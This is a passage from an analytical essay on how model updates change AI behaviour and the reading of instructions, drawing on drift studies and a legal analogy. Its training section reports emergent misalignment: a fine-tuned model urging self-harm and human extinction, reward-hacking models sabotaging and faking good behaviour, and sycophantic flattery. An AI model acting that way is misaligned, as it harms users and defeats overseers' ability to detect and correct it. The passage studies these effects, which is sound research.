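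The prompt also told the models to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 did so, writing 638 characters on average. In June, it wrote about four, just enough for "yes" or "no". When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, GPT-4's score fell only about 9 points, from 59.6 percent in March to 51.0 percent in June. So about 24 of the 33 points it lost with the instruction were lost because it no longer benefited from thinking step by step.

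GPT-3.5's poor score in March has a similar explanation. It tended to answer "No" before reasoning. Its reasoning sometimes then led to the correct answer, "Yes", but the grading counted the first answer. In the programming task, an answer counted only if the code ran exactly as the model wrote it, so a correct program could fail because of a stray formatting mark. Both models made more formatting mistakes in June.

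These scores can therefore make changed behaviour look like lost ability. The change still hurt any customer whose software needed the step-by-step working. The changed behaviour is also the study's most relevant finding on how a model reads instructions. Chen and colleagues also tested simple instructions, such as requests for a particular format, and found that GPT-4 followed most of them in March but failed most of them in June. Because OpenAI had labelled the two snapshots by date, the researchers could attribute the difference to the June release as a whole, but not to any particular part of it.

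### Why a change in a model is a statistical question

A model usually samples each answer from a range of probable ones, so it may forward a message on one run and ignore the same message on the next.

A model's answer can also depend on how a question is phrased. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on twenty moral dilemmas, in about 1.35 million trials. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and others asked whether it opposed it. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to both every time. Asking only one of the questions would have given a false idea of the model's position.

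What a tester can measure is how often a model responds in a certain way to a certain kind of case. Suppose the office with the email assistant tries it on 400 test messages before an update, and it forwards 248 of them, or 62 percent. After the update, the office tries another 400 messages of the same kind, and the assistant forwards 280, or 70 percent. The difference is 8 points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance, is

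√(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.70 × 0.30/400) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent interval of about 1.5 to 14.5 points. The interval excludes zero, so the office might conclude that the assistant has changed.

That conclusion assumes that each message is a separate draw and that nothing shifts a whole batch at once. The office can check this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Before the update, it sends the old version 400 messages on one day and another 400 on a different day, and repeats this for many pairs of days. If the gaps between batches have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, the formula was right and an 8-point change stands out. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the interval widens to roughly −2 to 18 points, and the office can no longer say that the update changed anything. The office needs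 to run the null test before the provider withdraws the old version.

Models differ greatly in how often they give the same answer to a repeated prompt. Huang sent some models identical prompts days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8 percent of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5 percent of the time after four. GPT-5.6 Luna matched its earlier answers only 85.6 percent of the time after three to fourteen days. A change in one answer in seven would therefore strongly suggest an update in Sonnet 4.5 but would be normal for Luna. Luna's average stance on the dilemmas hardly moved, however, because the individual changes largely cancelled out.

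Failing to find a difference doesn't show that a model is stable. If the office had measured 62 percent and then 63 percent, the interval for the change would run from about −6 to 8 points, so the true change could still be large enough to matter. The office would need about 4,500 messages for each version to reduce the margin to 2 points either way.

### A reversal behind a name ending in "latest"

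Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran each of 14 scenarios with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, on the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface (API), for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. Two research assistants scored every reply for behaviours such as flattery, reinforcing a delusion, pushing back or suggesting outside help.

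One API endpoint reportedly showed "a complete reversal in behavior" when researchers tested it again two months later. But the endpoints they used, "chatgpt-4o-latest" and "gpt-5-chat-latest", are aliases that can point to different models over time. The reversal therefore doesn't show that a fixed model changed, only that a test result from an alias can become misleading within two months.

The test was also small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 between their overall scores. A complete reversal might well be detectable despite that much noise, but a subtler change probably wouldn't be.

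### The same snapshot a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two ways a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider serves it differently, such as with new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or retires the model, or redirects its name. Google's changelog records a case of product drift in October 2026, when requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash began going to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

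Facchini looked for both kinds of drift by having models from five providers act as venture investors. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles combined the founder's name, gender and university in 216 ways, and each was tested 25 times, so testing one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls. The three waves, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, took 248,400 calls in total. More than three-quarters of these were in October, when each model judged six pitches.

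Only one of the four models from the first wave, a GPT-4.1 snapshot dated April 14, 2025, was still available under the same name a year later. It received the same prompts, character for character, in both years. In 2025, the model gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money than other founders, and in 2026 the gap was 0.37. In 2025, it also favoured founders with French names over those with white American names by 0.30 standard deviations, but this preference had disappeared by 2026. Facchini tested nine such effects together and found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would turn up about once in 200 comparisons.

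It is fairly clear that the model's pattern of preferences changed, but the evidence for any one effect is much weaker. The model answered thousands of prompts, but they contained only 36 founder names, six of them French. If each answer counts as independent evidence, the changes for elite universities and French names are both statistically significant. If each name counts as one unit of evidence instead, neither change is significant after correcting for testing nine effects at once. This stricter method better indicates how the model would treat founders whose names were not in the test.

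The October wave served as a null test over five weeks. The elite-university gap rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. For four effects, including that gap and the preference for French names, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. For three more effects, the two changes were of similar size, so the yearly changes could easily be noise. But a single repeat after five weeks can't show how much results would vary over a year without an update.

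In 2025, the test software didn't record which model had actually answered, and the answers alone can't show whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or quietly substituted another model under the same name. The finding is therefore only that the model offered under that name behaved differently, and "version drift" is an interpretation of it. Facchini also settled on the hypotheses about drift only after collecting the first two waves, and describes those results as a check on the theory rather than a confirmation of it.

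The evidence for product drift is stronger. Facchini compared each of the four original models with a newer one from the same provider, and the pattern of preferences differed in every pair. The older models from Google, DeepSeek and Mistral were tested a year before their successors, so the passage of time might explain some of the difference. It can't explain the difference between the two OpenAI models, which were tested on the same day.

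Some preferences persisted through these replacements. All the models gave more money to founders from elite universities, but in different ways. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders about 33 points more often than other founders, but gave those it funded only about €9,400 more. A customer who checked only investment sizes would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

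Two other models changed within five weeks. In GPT-5.6 Sol, the elite-university gap halved, from 0.34 to 0.17. But it had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run, so Facchini treats the model as unstable rather than updated. In Claude Fable 5.1, the gap grew from 0.71 to 0.88, and that change did remain significant after the stricter correction. However, the first fifth of the October run took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, so serving conditions may have changed partway through. With only one repeat, Facchini could not tell a lasting change from noise.

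### One habit changed and another didn't

Huang found a more selective change in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says in its documentation that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. It says that it may change the systems around the model, including routing, safety classifiers and sampling, and that these changes may produce "minor differences".

In a side study, Huang compared 768 matched trials from June and August 2026, all sent through the same client software. With reasoning switched off, the model's sensitivity to the order of the answer options roughly halved in seven weeks, from −0.176 to −0.091. Its sensitivity to whether the question said "approve" or "oppose" stayed at −0.273. Over the same period, the model began refusing two dilemmas set in a veterinary practice. At the low reasoning setting, its visible reasoning fell from an average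 of 279 characters to none.

The figure for option order comes from only 11 matched groups of questions. Two larger comparisons showed drops of 41 to 48 percent, so the direction is credible even though the exact size isn't. The other measure didn't move, which makes a fault in the test less likely, since a fault would probably have affected both. But Huang ran the null tests with identical prompts on other models, so it's unclear how much Sonnet 4.6 varies from month to month when nothing has changed.

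An overall score could have missed this change. If the office tracked only the share of messages its assistant forwarded, that share might stay steady while the assistant became better at handling one kind of message and worse at another.

### A report of sudden change in GPT-4o

The most dramatic result, which is also the least reliable, comes from Liu (2026), *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. Liu used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers, and a program learned from those judgements which of 11 prompting strategies to favour. Liu measured how much training on text tasks affected the strategies the program later favoured in visual tasks, counting a score above 0.5 as a strong effect. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.176, and eight runs in June all scored exactly zero.

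Liu calls a silent update the "only plausible explanation" for the zeros, but the requests went through a third-party proxy, which may have been at fault. On June 27, Liu tested the same GPT-4o snapshot through a different service, and the strong effect returned, averaging 1.254 over five runs. An update could explain the zeros only if OpenAI undid it within weeks or the two services were reaching different versions. A broken connection or a data error is at least as likely. Elsewhere in the same work, Liu excludes another set of GPT-4o zeros as a data artefact.

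The account of the checks is also inconsistent. Liu lists the June 27 run as a completed test of the official API, but says in the limitations that nobody attempted one. The difference between May and June is too large to be chance (p < 0.0001), but a significance test can't show whether the model was updated or the proxy was faulty.

### What outside tests can't reveal

None of these studies can show what the provider intended. When GPT-4 stopped writing out its steps, OpenAI might have wanted shorter answers or been trying to improve something else. The missing reasoning in Sonnet 4.6 could have come from a deliberate saving or a bug. The answers would look the same either way. Finding out whether a company knew about a change requires looking at what it has said, including the notice periods that Facchini also reviewed.

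That gap matters less to the legal analogy than it might seem, because the *Fox* test doesn't depend on motive either. A well-designed model test could give customers grounds to ask a provider to explain a change, whatever the reason for it.

It is also hard to tell which layer has changed. If Anthropic's account of its identifiers is right, the change in Sonnet 4.6 came from the system around the model, but Huang could not identify the mechanism. The surface layer can matter just as much. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website, and that the website version suggested outside help 40 times as often. Yet OpenAI describes those API models as a way to evaluate how its chatbot behaves. A researcher who tested through the API in spring and on the website in summer could easily mistake the difference for the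 effect of an update.

The tester's own software can cause similar confusion. Huang found that Claude's command-line tool by default adds a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering to whatever the user sends. If the tool's developer rewrites that text between two tests, the model receives a different prompt even when the user asks the same question.

### Changed readings and other changes

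Most of these studies did not measure how a model interprets instructions. Chen and colleagues mainly measured accuracy and willingness to answer, Kirgis and colleagues measured the tone and safety of conversations, Facchini measured bias, and Huang measured how the form of a question affects the answer. A model can change in any of these respects without interpreting instructions differently. For example, GPT-4.1 could lose its preference for French names and still interpret "decide whether to invest" the same way.

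The closest evidence on whether updates change how a model interprets instructions comes from the 2023 tests of GPT-4, in which the June version stopped following the instruction to "think step by step." But that instruction leaves little room for interpretation, so ignoring it is closer to a malfunction than to a new interpretation. None of the studies tracked changes in how a model applies a general term such as "urgent" to many borderline cases, where the legal doctrine would be most useful.

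The office could run such a test by sending both versions the same 400 messages and comparing each pair of results. Suppose the new version forwards 80 advertisements headed "URGENT" that the old one ignored, and ignores 48 real emergencies that the old one forwarded. The number of messages forwarded rises by 32, from 62 to 70 percent, but the assistant has changed its treatment of 128 messages. In a null test, with no update at all, a model as consistent as Sonnet 4.5 was in Huang's repeats would change its answer on about 5 of 400 messages, and one as variable as Luna on about 58, so 128 would be well above the usual level in either case. Since nearly all the new mistakes depend on the word "urgent", the office would also have good evidence of the new reading.

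The office could then check whether the assistant had lost an ability or now interpreted the instruction differently by showing the new version the 48 missed emergencies and asking whether each one needs attention today. If the assistant says "no" about the water on the fuse box, it may have become worse at recognising danger. If it says "yes" but still doesn't forward the message, it can recognise the danger but probably no longer thinks "forward urgent messages" covers it.

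## Experiments on how training changes the reading of instructions

Tests from outside can show that an assistant has begun to treat "urgent" as a keyword, but not how a provider that only wanted tidier summaries could have caused this. Researchers who train models themselves can more easily explain it, because they know what they changed.

### Why a narrow change can spread

A language model follows different instructions using largely the same weights, so training it to summarise reports can also change how it sorts email.

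In the simplest form of training, each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ). Here L measures the model's error on the training examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Now take a message x that isn't among the examples, and let f(x) be the model's probability of forwarding it. The same step changes f(x) by approximately

−η ∇f(x) · ∇L(θ).

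Training a model on summaries leaves its treatment of email unchanged only if the two tasks depend on different weights or the effects happen to cancel out. The training does nothing to ensure this, so a developer who wants to keep the old treatment of email has to include email in the training or test for the change afterwards.

The formula doesn't predict which side effects will occur, and researchers disagree about why some narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some think the training strengthens a harmful persona already in the model, others attribute the effects to the intentions that the training examples imply, and others to the training process itself.

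### Insecure code, harmless data and cheating on tests

In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) only on insecure computer code. Domingues and colleagues recount that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

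Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025). The model's response to insecure code therefore seems to have depended on the code's apparent purpose. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in a later test of open models, the educational version also raised misalignment somewhat.

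The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 percent on eight questions picked for interesting behaviour, but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Three became significantly more misaligned once, and only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so both times. Those two were among the largest models tested, which may help explain why Dickson found a misalignment rate of only 0.68 percent in nine smaller open models, up from 0.07 percent before training.

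Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid this misalignment by stopping training earlier. They tested copies of each model saved during training. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, the last copy without a statistically significant amount had already learned at least 90 percent of the coding task. But such a copy can still have changed slightly, and developers must measure the side effect throughout training to know when to stop. That is feasible for known dangers but much harder for an unforeseen change in how a model handles email.

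Seemingly trivial details of the training data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the model could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so a provider that avoids training on insecure code may still weaken them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the same effect in two open models trained on correct medical advice. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, and they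 used only 35 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

MacDiarmid and colleagues did the work closest to a commercial developer's normal training. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, collecting its training reward without doing the work properly. Kaplan recounts that the model became misaligned on six evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for faking good behaviour. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks rather than answering questions, so a developer who tested only in chat would have concluded that the training had fixed the problem.

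### Kaplan's measured doses

Kaplan asked how much harmful training it takes before a test can detect the effect. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the harmful content differed between versions. He compared each version with the one trained entirely on correct advice to separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

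He then put three sets of questions, or batteries, to each version:

- **Self-interest:** 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model would decline resources or powers that its task didn't require.
- **Oversight:** another 30 questions in six wordings, on whether it would accept being stopped or modified.
- **Harmful requests:** 35 requests from a standard safety benchmark, which the model should refuse.

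Another AI model classified the answers. Kaplan ran a null test by sampling every version twice. On self-interest, the two samples differed by 0.6 points on average, and the difference was significant in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

Qwen3.5-9B can reason before answering or reply directly, while Llama 3.1 8B always replies directly. The table gives Kaplan's self-interest results as the percentage-point change in how often each model gave the aligned answer.

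| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90 percent of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave worse answers at each higher percentage, although the change at 25 percent was too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen's medical advice followed the same pattern. After training on 75 percent harmful data, it gave harmful answers to 2 percent of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with reasoning off.

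The null result at 75 percent is fairly strong. Kaplan calculated that any change in self-interest with reasoning on was probably smaller than 3 points in either direction, though readings from different servers could vary by about 3 points. He also measured activity inside the model along a direction associated with seeking power. At 75 percent harmful, this had moved 71 percent of the way to its value in the fully harmful version. This internal measure can show that a model has changed but not whether the change is harmful, because training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the answers more self-interested.

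When 75 percent of the training examples were harmful, allowing Qwen just 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few short paragraphs, reduced the shift from 21 points to 5. Qwen reached a selfish conclusion in its reasoning and then gave a respectable answer in fewer than 2 percent of replies, so this doesn't explain the reduction. Kaplan suggests that the medical examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning, or that reasoning allows its earlier safety training to take effect. He could test the first explanation by adding reasoning to the examples, but hasn't yet done so.

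### What a developer could know

Suppose a developer trained the 75 percent version without realising that the data was bad, then ran Kaplan's tests with reasoning on. The developer would find no shift in self-interest and could honestly report having checked. But a customer who switched reasoning off to save money would get a model that gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often.

An agency can reread its old rulings, but a developer has to find its model's old and new behaviour by experiment, and the results depend on the settings and questions it chooses. If an awareness duty modelled on *Fox* covered only the changes a developer knew about, the developer could reduce its obligations by testing less. The duty would therefore need to require developers to test for changes and report which settings they tested and how small a change they could have detected.

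A single overall score wouldn't be enough, because it can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary run, which covered seven kinds of behaviour, fully harmful training lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, but it lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points.

Developers can also search for changes they haven't thought of. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using two methods. In one, a language model describes how the versions' answers differ. The other draws on a second model's internal features. Both methods showed that the newer version used more tables, which nobody had documented. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 0.7 percent of the older version's answers and 13.9 percent of the newer one's. Tables are easy to spot in any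 answer, but a new threshold for urgency would appear only in messages near the borderline.

### One rule, five readers

Most of these experiments measure a model's behavior rather than its interpretation of instructions. He, Nadeem and colleagues studied interpretation directly in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They rewrote 56 rules from the principles Anthropic had published for its Claude models, such as "minimize overall threats to humanity", as requirements for a response. Then they asked five open models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

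For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others on more than half of a sample of 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. For two rules, including one that says responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85 percent of cases. One model differing from the rest was enough to count as disagreement, so these figures don't mean that the models were evenly split.

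He and colleagues then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. They told all five models to follow the same interpretive strategy, choosing from 12 based on legal methods. One strategy held the model to the ordinary meaning of the words, for example, while another asked what the rule's designer would have wanted it to achieve. To measure disagreement, they used entropy:

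D = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of models giving each answer. D is zero if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. Without a prescribed strategy, disagreement was at or near its highest for every rule. The benefit of any one strategy depended on the rule, though. Most helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one strategy removed more disagreement than it introduced.

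Rewriting the rules had a larger effect in a narrower test. He and colleagues had a single model apply all 12 strategies to each rule, and again chose the five rules with the most disagreement. An automated rewriter then searched for wording that would produce the same answer under every strategy. The best versions lowered average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. He and colleagues didn't show that the new wording would also make different models agree.

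Rewording a rule to make it clearer can also change what it requires. One revision changed a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture to say that they must not "promote or condone" it. A response that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule but arguably not the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the revision, however, saw no substantial change in meaning. Another method turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand for a safety-promoting song or rhyme. Models might well agree on whether a response contains a song, but their agreement wouldn't make the rule useful.

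He et al. compared different models, not successive versions of one model. Their results imply that a provider could change how a rule works by switching to a model from a different family, even if the rule's wording stayed the same. They don't show how often ordinary updates have this effect. The panel included two generations each of Qwen and Gemma, but the disagreement figures combine all five models. A provider might make its updates more consistent by publishing an interpretive strategy and keeping it the same across versions, but that would need a separate test.

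### Successive versions under the same instructions

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, provides much more direct evidence about updates. He had 20 commercial models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using the conference's review form. Each model rated papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Like the instruction "forward urgent messages", the form leaves much to the model's judgement.

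Of 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that received a 3 or 4 was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released seven months earlier. The share was 53 points lower with Gemini 4 Hydrogen than with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 60 papers. These drops were far larger than the models' normal variation. When Guo repeated the test with each Opus version on 24 papers, only one paper moved between acceptance and rejection.

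The update took Opus from much more generous than human reviewers to considerably harsher, so it would be hard to call the change a simple correction. On the smaller set, 31 percent of the human reviewers' ratings were a 3 or 4, compared with 82 percent of Opus 4.6's and 12 percent of Opus 5.5's. The line between acceptance and rejection moved more than the ranking of papers did. The two versions still largely agreed on which papers were better, with a correlation of 0.73 between their rankings on another 57 papers.

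A more explicit instruction widened the gap between the two versions. Guo told both that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30 percent should receive a 3 or 4. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12 percent, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92 percent. Although a model that sees one paper at a time can't fill a quota, it can adjust its standard.

Guo also tried to separate the faults a model finds in a paper from how it turns them into a rating. He removed the scores from each version's reviews and had both versions rate the remaining text. Switching from the older critiques to the newer ones lowered the acceptance share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini, so much of the change came from the faults that the newer versions reported. Opus 4.6 also rated papers much more favorably in its own full reviews than when it rated the same critiques separately. This gap was much smaller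 for Opus 5.5, which accounted for another 30 points of the drop.

Not every update had such effects. OpenAI's models accepted few papers in every generation. Guo examined 11 steps from one generation to the next, and 5 of them changed the share of papers accepted by no more than 12 percentage points. Like the other outside tests, Guo's can't show whether Anthropic intended the harsher reviews.

Smaller details of wording can also have a different effect in later models. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. Adding "right?" to a suggestion made an early Claude model 7 points more likely to agree, but a later one 32 points less likely. The effect also reversed in the GPT and Qwen lines. A customer who wrote prompts in this style could get the opposite result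 after an upgrade. Because the models differ in size and training as well as age, Parikh can't say what caused the reversal.

A developer also can't assume that a new version has kept an improvement made in an earlier one. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that Claude Opus became less likely to use illegitimate shortcuts on science problems through version 4.7, but that version 4.8 used them more often and scored lower.

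### From the laboratory to commercial updates

Kaplan's result is the strongest evidence that a developer can test a model and still miss a change, but it comes from two open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters, so larger models may be more vulnerable to bad data. But their reasoning might also correct more of the damage. Kaplan calls this the most pressing open question.

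He also induced the change on purpose, with far more harmful data than a careful provider would use, and trained most versions only once. He didn't test any commercial update, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025. The experiments with harmless data are closer to normal practice, but they mostly concern refusals, which developers already know to check.

Many of these studies also depend on AI judges. Domingues and colleagues note that changing the judge or the threshold can substantially change the misalignment rate for the same set of answers. They used two judges for their benchmark, which covers eight kinds of misbehaviour, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel out when it scores a model before and after a change. That is a good defence of his comparisons,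 unless the change is in something the judge can't recognise.

Guo's main result avoids this difficulty because it uses ratings the models themselves gave. It also concerns real commercial models, but Guo could see only their answers, not the training that changed them. Developers have both versions of a model and the training records, so unlike outsiders, they could give both versions the same borderline cases and trace any difference to a particular change in training.

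## Developers' own accounts of changed behaviour

A developer can compare both versions of a model and look up what it changed in training, so its own account is often the best evidence of what an update was for. Such accounts also help show whether changes in how a model interprets instructions are usually accidental. If they are, the change-in-position doctrine has little relevance, because it requires an agency to explain a choice.

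Whether a developer meant to change a model's behaviour is a separate question from whether it told users. A company may announce an update without knowing its most important effect, or it may intend an effect and not mention it. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of several updates. These can show what happens at one company, but not how often it happens across the industry.

### A model trained to be more literal

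OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. According to the *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, the company trained it to follow instructions "more closely and more literally" than earlier models, which had tended to infer what users meant. OpenAI warned developers that prompts written for other models might not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 was less likely to follow rules that a prompt only implied.

OpenAI's account comes close to an agency openly changing its reading. OpenAI described the old and new behaviour and said it preferred the new one because developers could steer a literal model more easily. It said a single firm sentence would "almost always" correct unexpected behaviour. It also took some account of reliance by warning developers and advising them to build their own tests. An agency that did as much would probably satisfy the awareness requirement in *Fox*.

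But OpenAI announced a new method of interpretation, which doesn't determine how the model will treat any particular word. "Urgent" literally means needing prompt attention, and water dripping onto a fuse box needs it, so a more literal assistant might still forward the caretaker's message. Or it might find no definition of "urgent" in its instructions and look only for the word itself. The office would have to test the new model to find out. If the assistant did miss the message, the office would have to notice the problem before it could add, "Treat a message as urgent if someone could be hurt before the next working day, whether or not the sender uses the word."

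The guide also warns that when two instructions conflict, GPT-4.1 tends to follow the one nearer the end of the prompt. Suppose the office's prompt begins with "forward urgent messages" and ends with "don't disturb the manager at weekends", and the caretaker writes on a Saturday. The order in which someone happened to type the two instructions could determine whether the manager hears about the water. OpenAI doesn't say whether it intended this tendency or whether earlier models shared it.

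### What counts as irrelevant

OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* gives "Do not include irrelevant information" as an example of an instruction that developers may need to rewrite for GPT-4.1. OpenAI predicts that the model might interpret it too cautiously and leave out essential details, or might include too much. The improved version limits the model to facts directly related to a named topic and excludes personal anecdotes, unrelated historical context and side discussions.

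As an example of the rewrite's effect, suppose the manager asks for a summary of the caretaker's report on the leak. The report contains four facts: water has reached the fuse box, a plumber moved the pipe last spring, a tenant got a shock from the stairwell light switch, and the caretaker will be away next week. A model that infers what the manager needs would probably keep all four, since the manager has to arrange a repair and someone must let the plumber in. A model that interprets "irrelevant" more strictly might drop the plumber's earlier work and the caretaker's absence, because neither describes the leak.

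The improved wording still leaves the model to judge whether historical context such as last spring's plumbing is "unrelated". The tenant's shock could count as a personal anecdote, so a model that follows the new prompt literally might leave out the most dangerous fact in the report. The rewritten instruction is easier to apply, but it also changes what the model is required to do. He and colleagues had the same problem when they reworded a rule about torture.

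In its guide, OpenAI suggests using GPT-4.1 to help with the rewriting. The model lists the instructions in a prompt, points out ambiguities and drafts a revision, which the developer then evaluates. GPT-4.1 may well flag that "irrelevant" is undefined. But it has no record of what the office meant by the word or how the previous model applied it, so the developer can only tell whether the revision restores the old result by testing it on the office's own examples. OpenAI had changed how its model interpreted instructions, and developers had to revise their prompts to recover the earlier results.

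### Tendencies that OpenAI found in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's guidance for a later model is more tentative. As of December 2, 2026, *Using GPT-6.2* offers sample prompts for "behaviors we've seen" in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra tends to write more concisely by default, so developers should revisit instructions such as "be concise". When a user's intent is unclear, Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. On long tasks, it can carry shorthand from its reasoning into its final answer.

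OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-4.1 to be literal, but it makes no such claim about Astra here. It may still have trained Astra to be brief and then described the result, so this wording doesn't prove that the behaviours were accidental. Developers therefore can't tell whether they are dealing with a policy that OpenAI will maintain or a quirk that the next update may remove. Similarly, if an agency reported only that its inspectors had begun refusing more applications, the report would show that the agency knew about the refusals, but not that it had decided on them.

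Either kind of behaviour can change what an old prompt does. "Be concise" may trim padding from a wordy model's answers but remove useful detail from a terse model's. The habit of waiting for confirmation could matter more to the office. If the caretaker's message is ambiguous, the assistant might draft a note to the manager, ask whether to send it and wait all weekend for an answer. In one of its sample prompts, OpenAI tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and carry on. But an assistant that takes this literally could still wait, because forwarding an email can't be undone.

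The same guidance covers some changes that OpenAI clearly chose to make. From GPT-6.2 onwards, its main programming interface places top-level instructions after the user's input. OpenAI explains how this affects caching, which lets developers avoid paying repeatedly to process the same text, but not how it affects conflicting instructions. If GPT-6.2, like GPT-4.1, tends to follow the later of two conflicting instructions, the move could change which one it follows even though the developer hasn't edited either. OpenAI does warn that answers may get worse because of another change, under which the interface discards the model's earlier reasoning after certain edits to a conversation.

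### The flattering update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective". Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

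OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

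Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the main signal rates a candid answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one. The developer tries out two new signals, each of which rates the flattering answer 0.40 higher, and gives each a weight of 15 percent. With only one of them in use, the candid answer keeps a small lead:

0.85 × 0.10 − 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.025.

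With both in use, the flattering answer wins:

0.70 × 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.40 = −0.05.

A developer who tested each signal separately would have approved both. OpenAI doesn't give the signals' real weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment, so the exact mechanism is uncertain.

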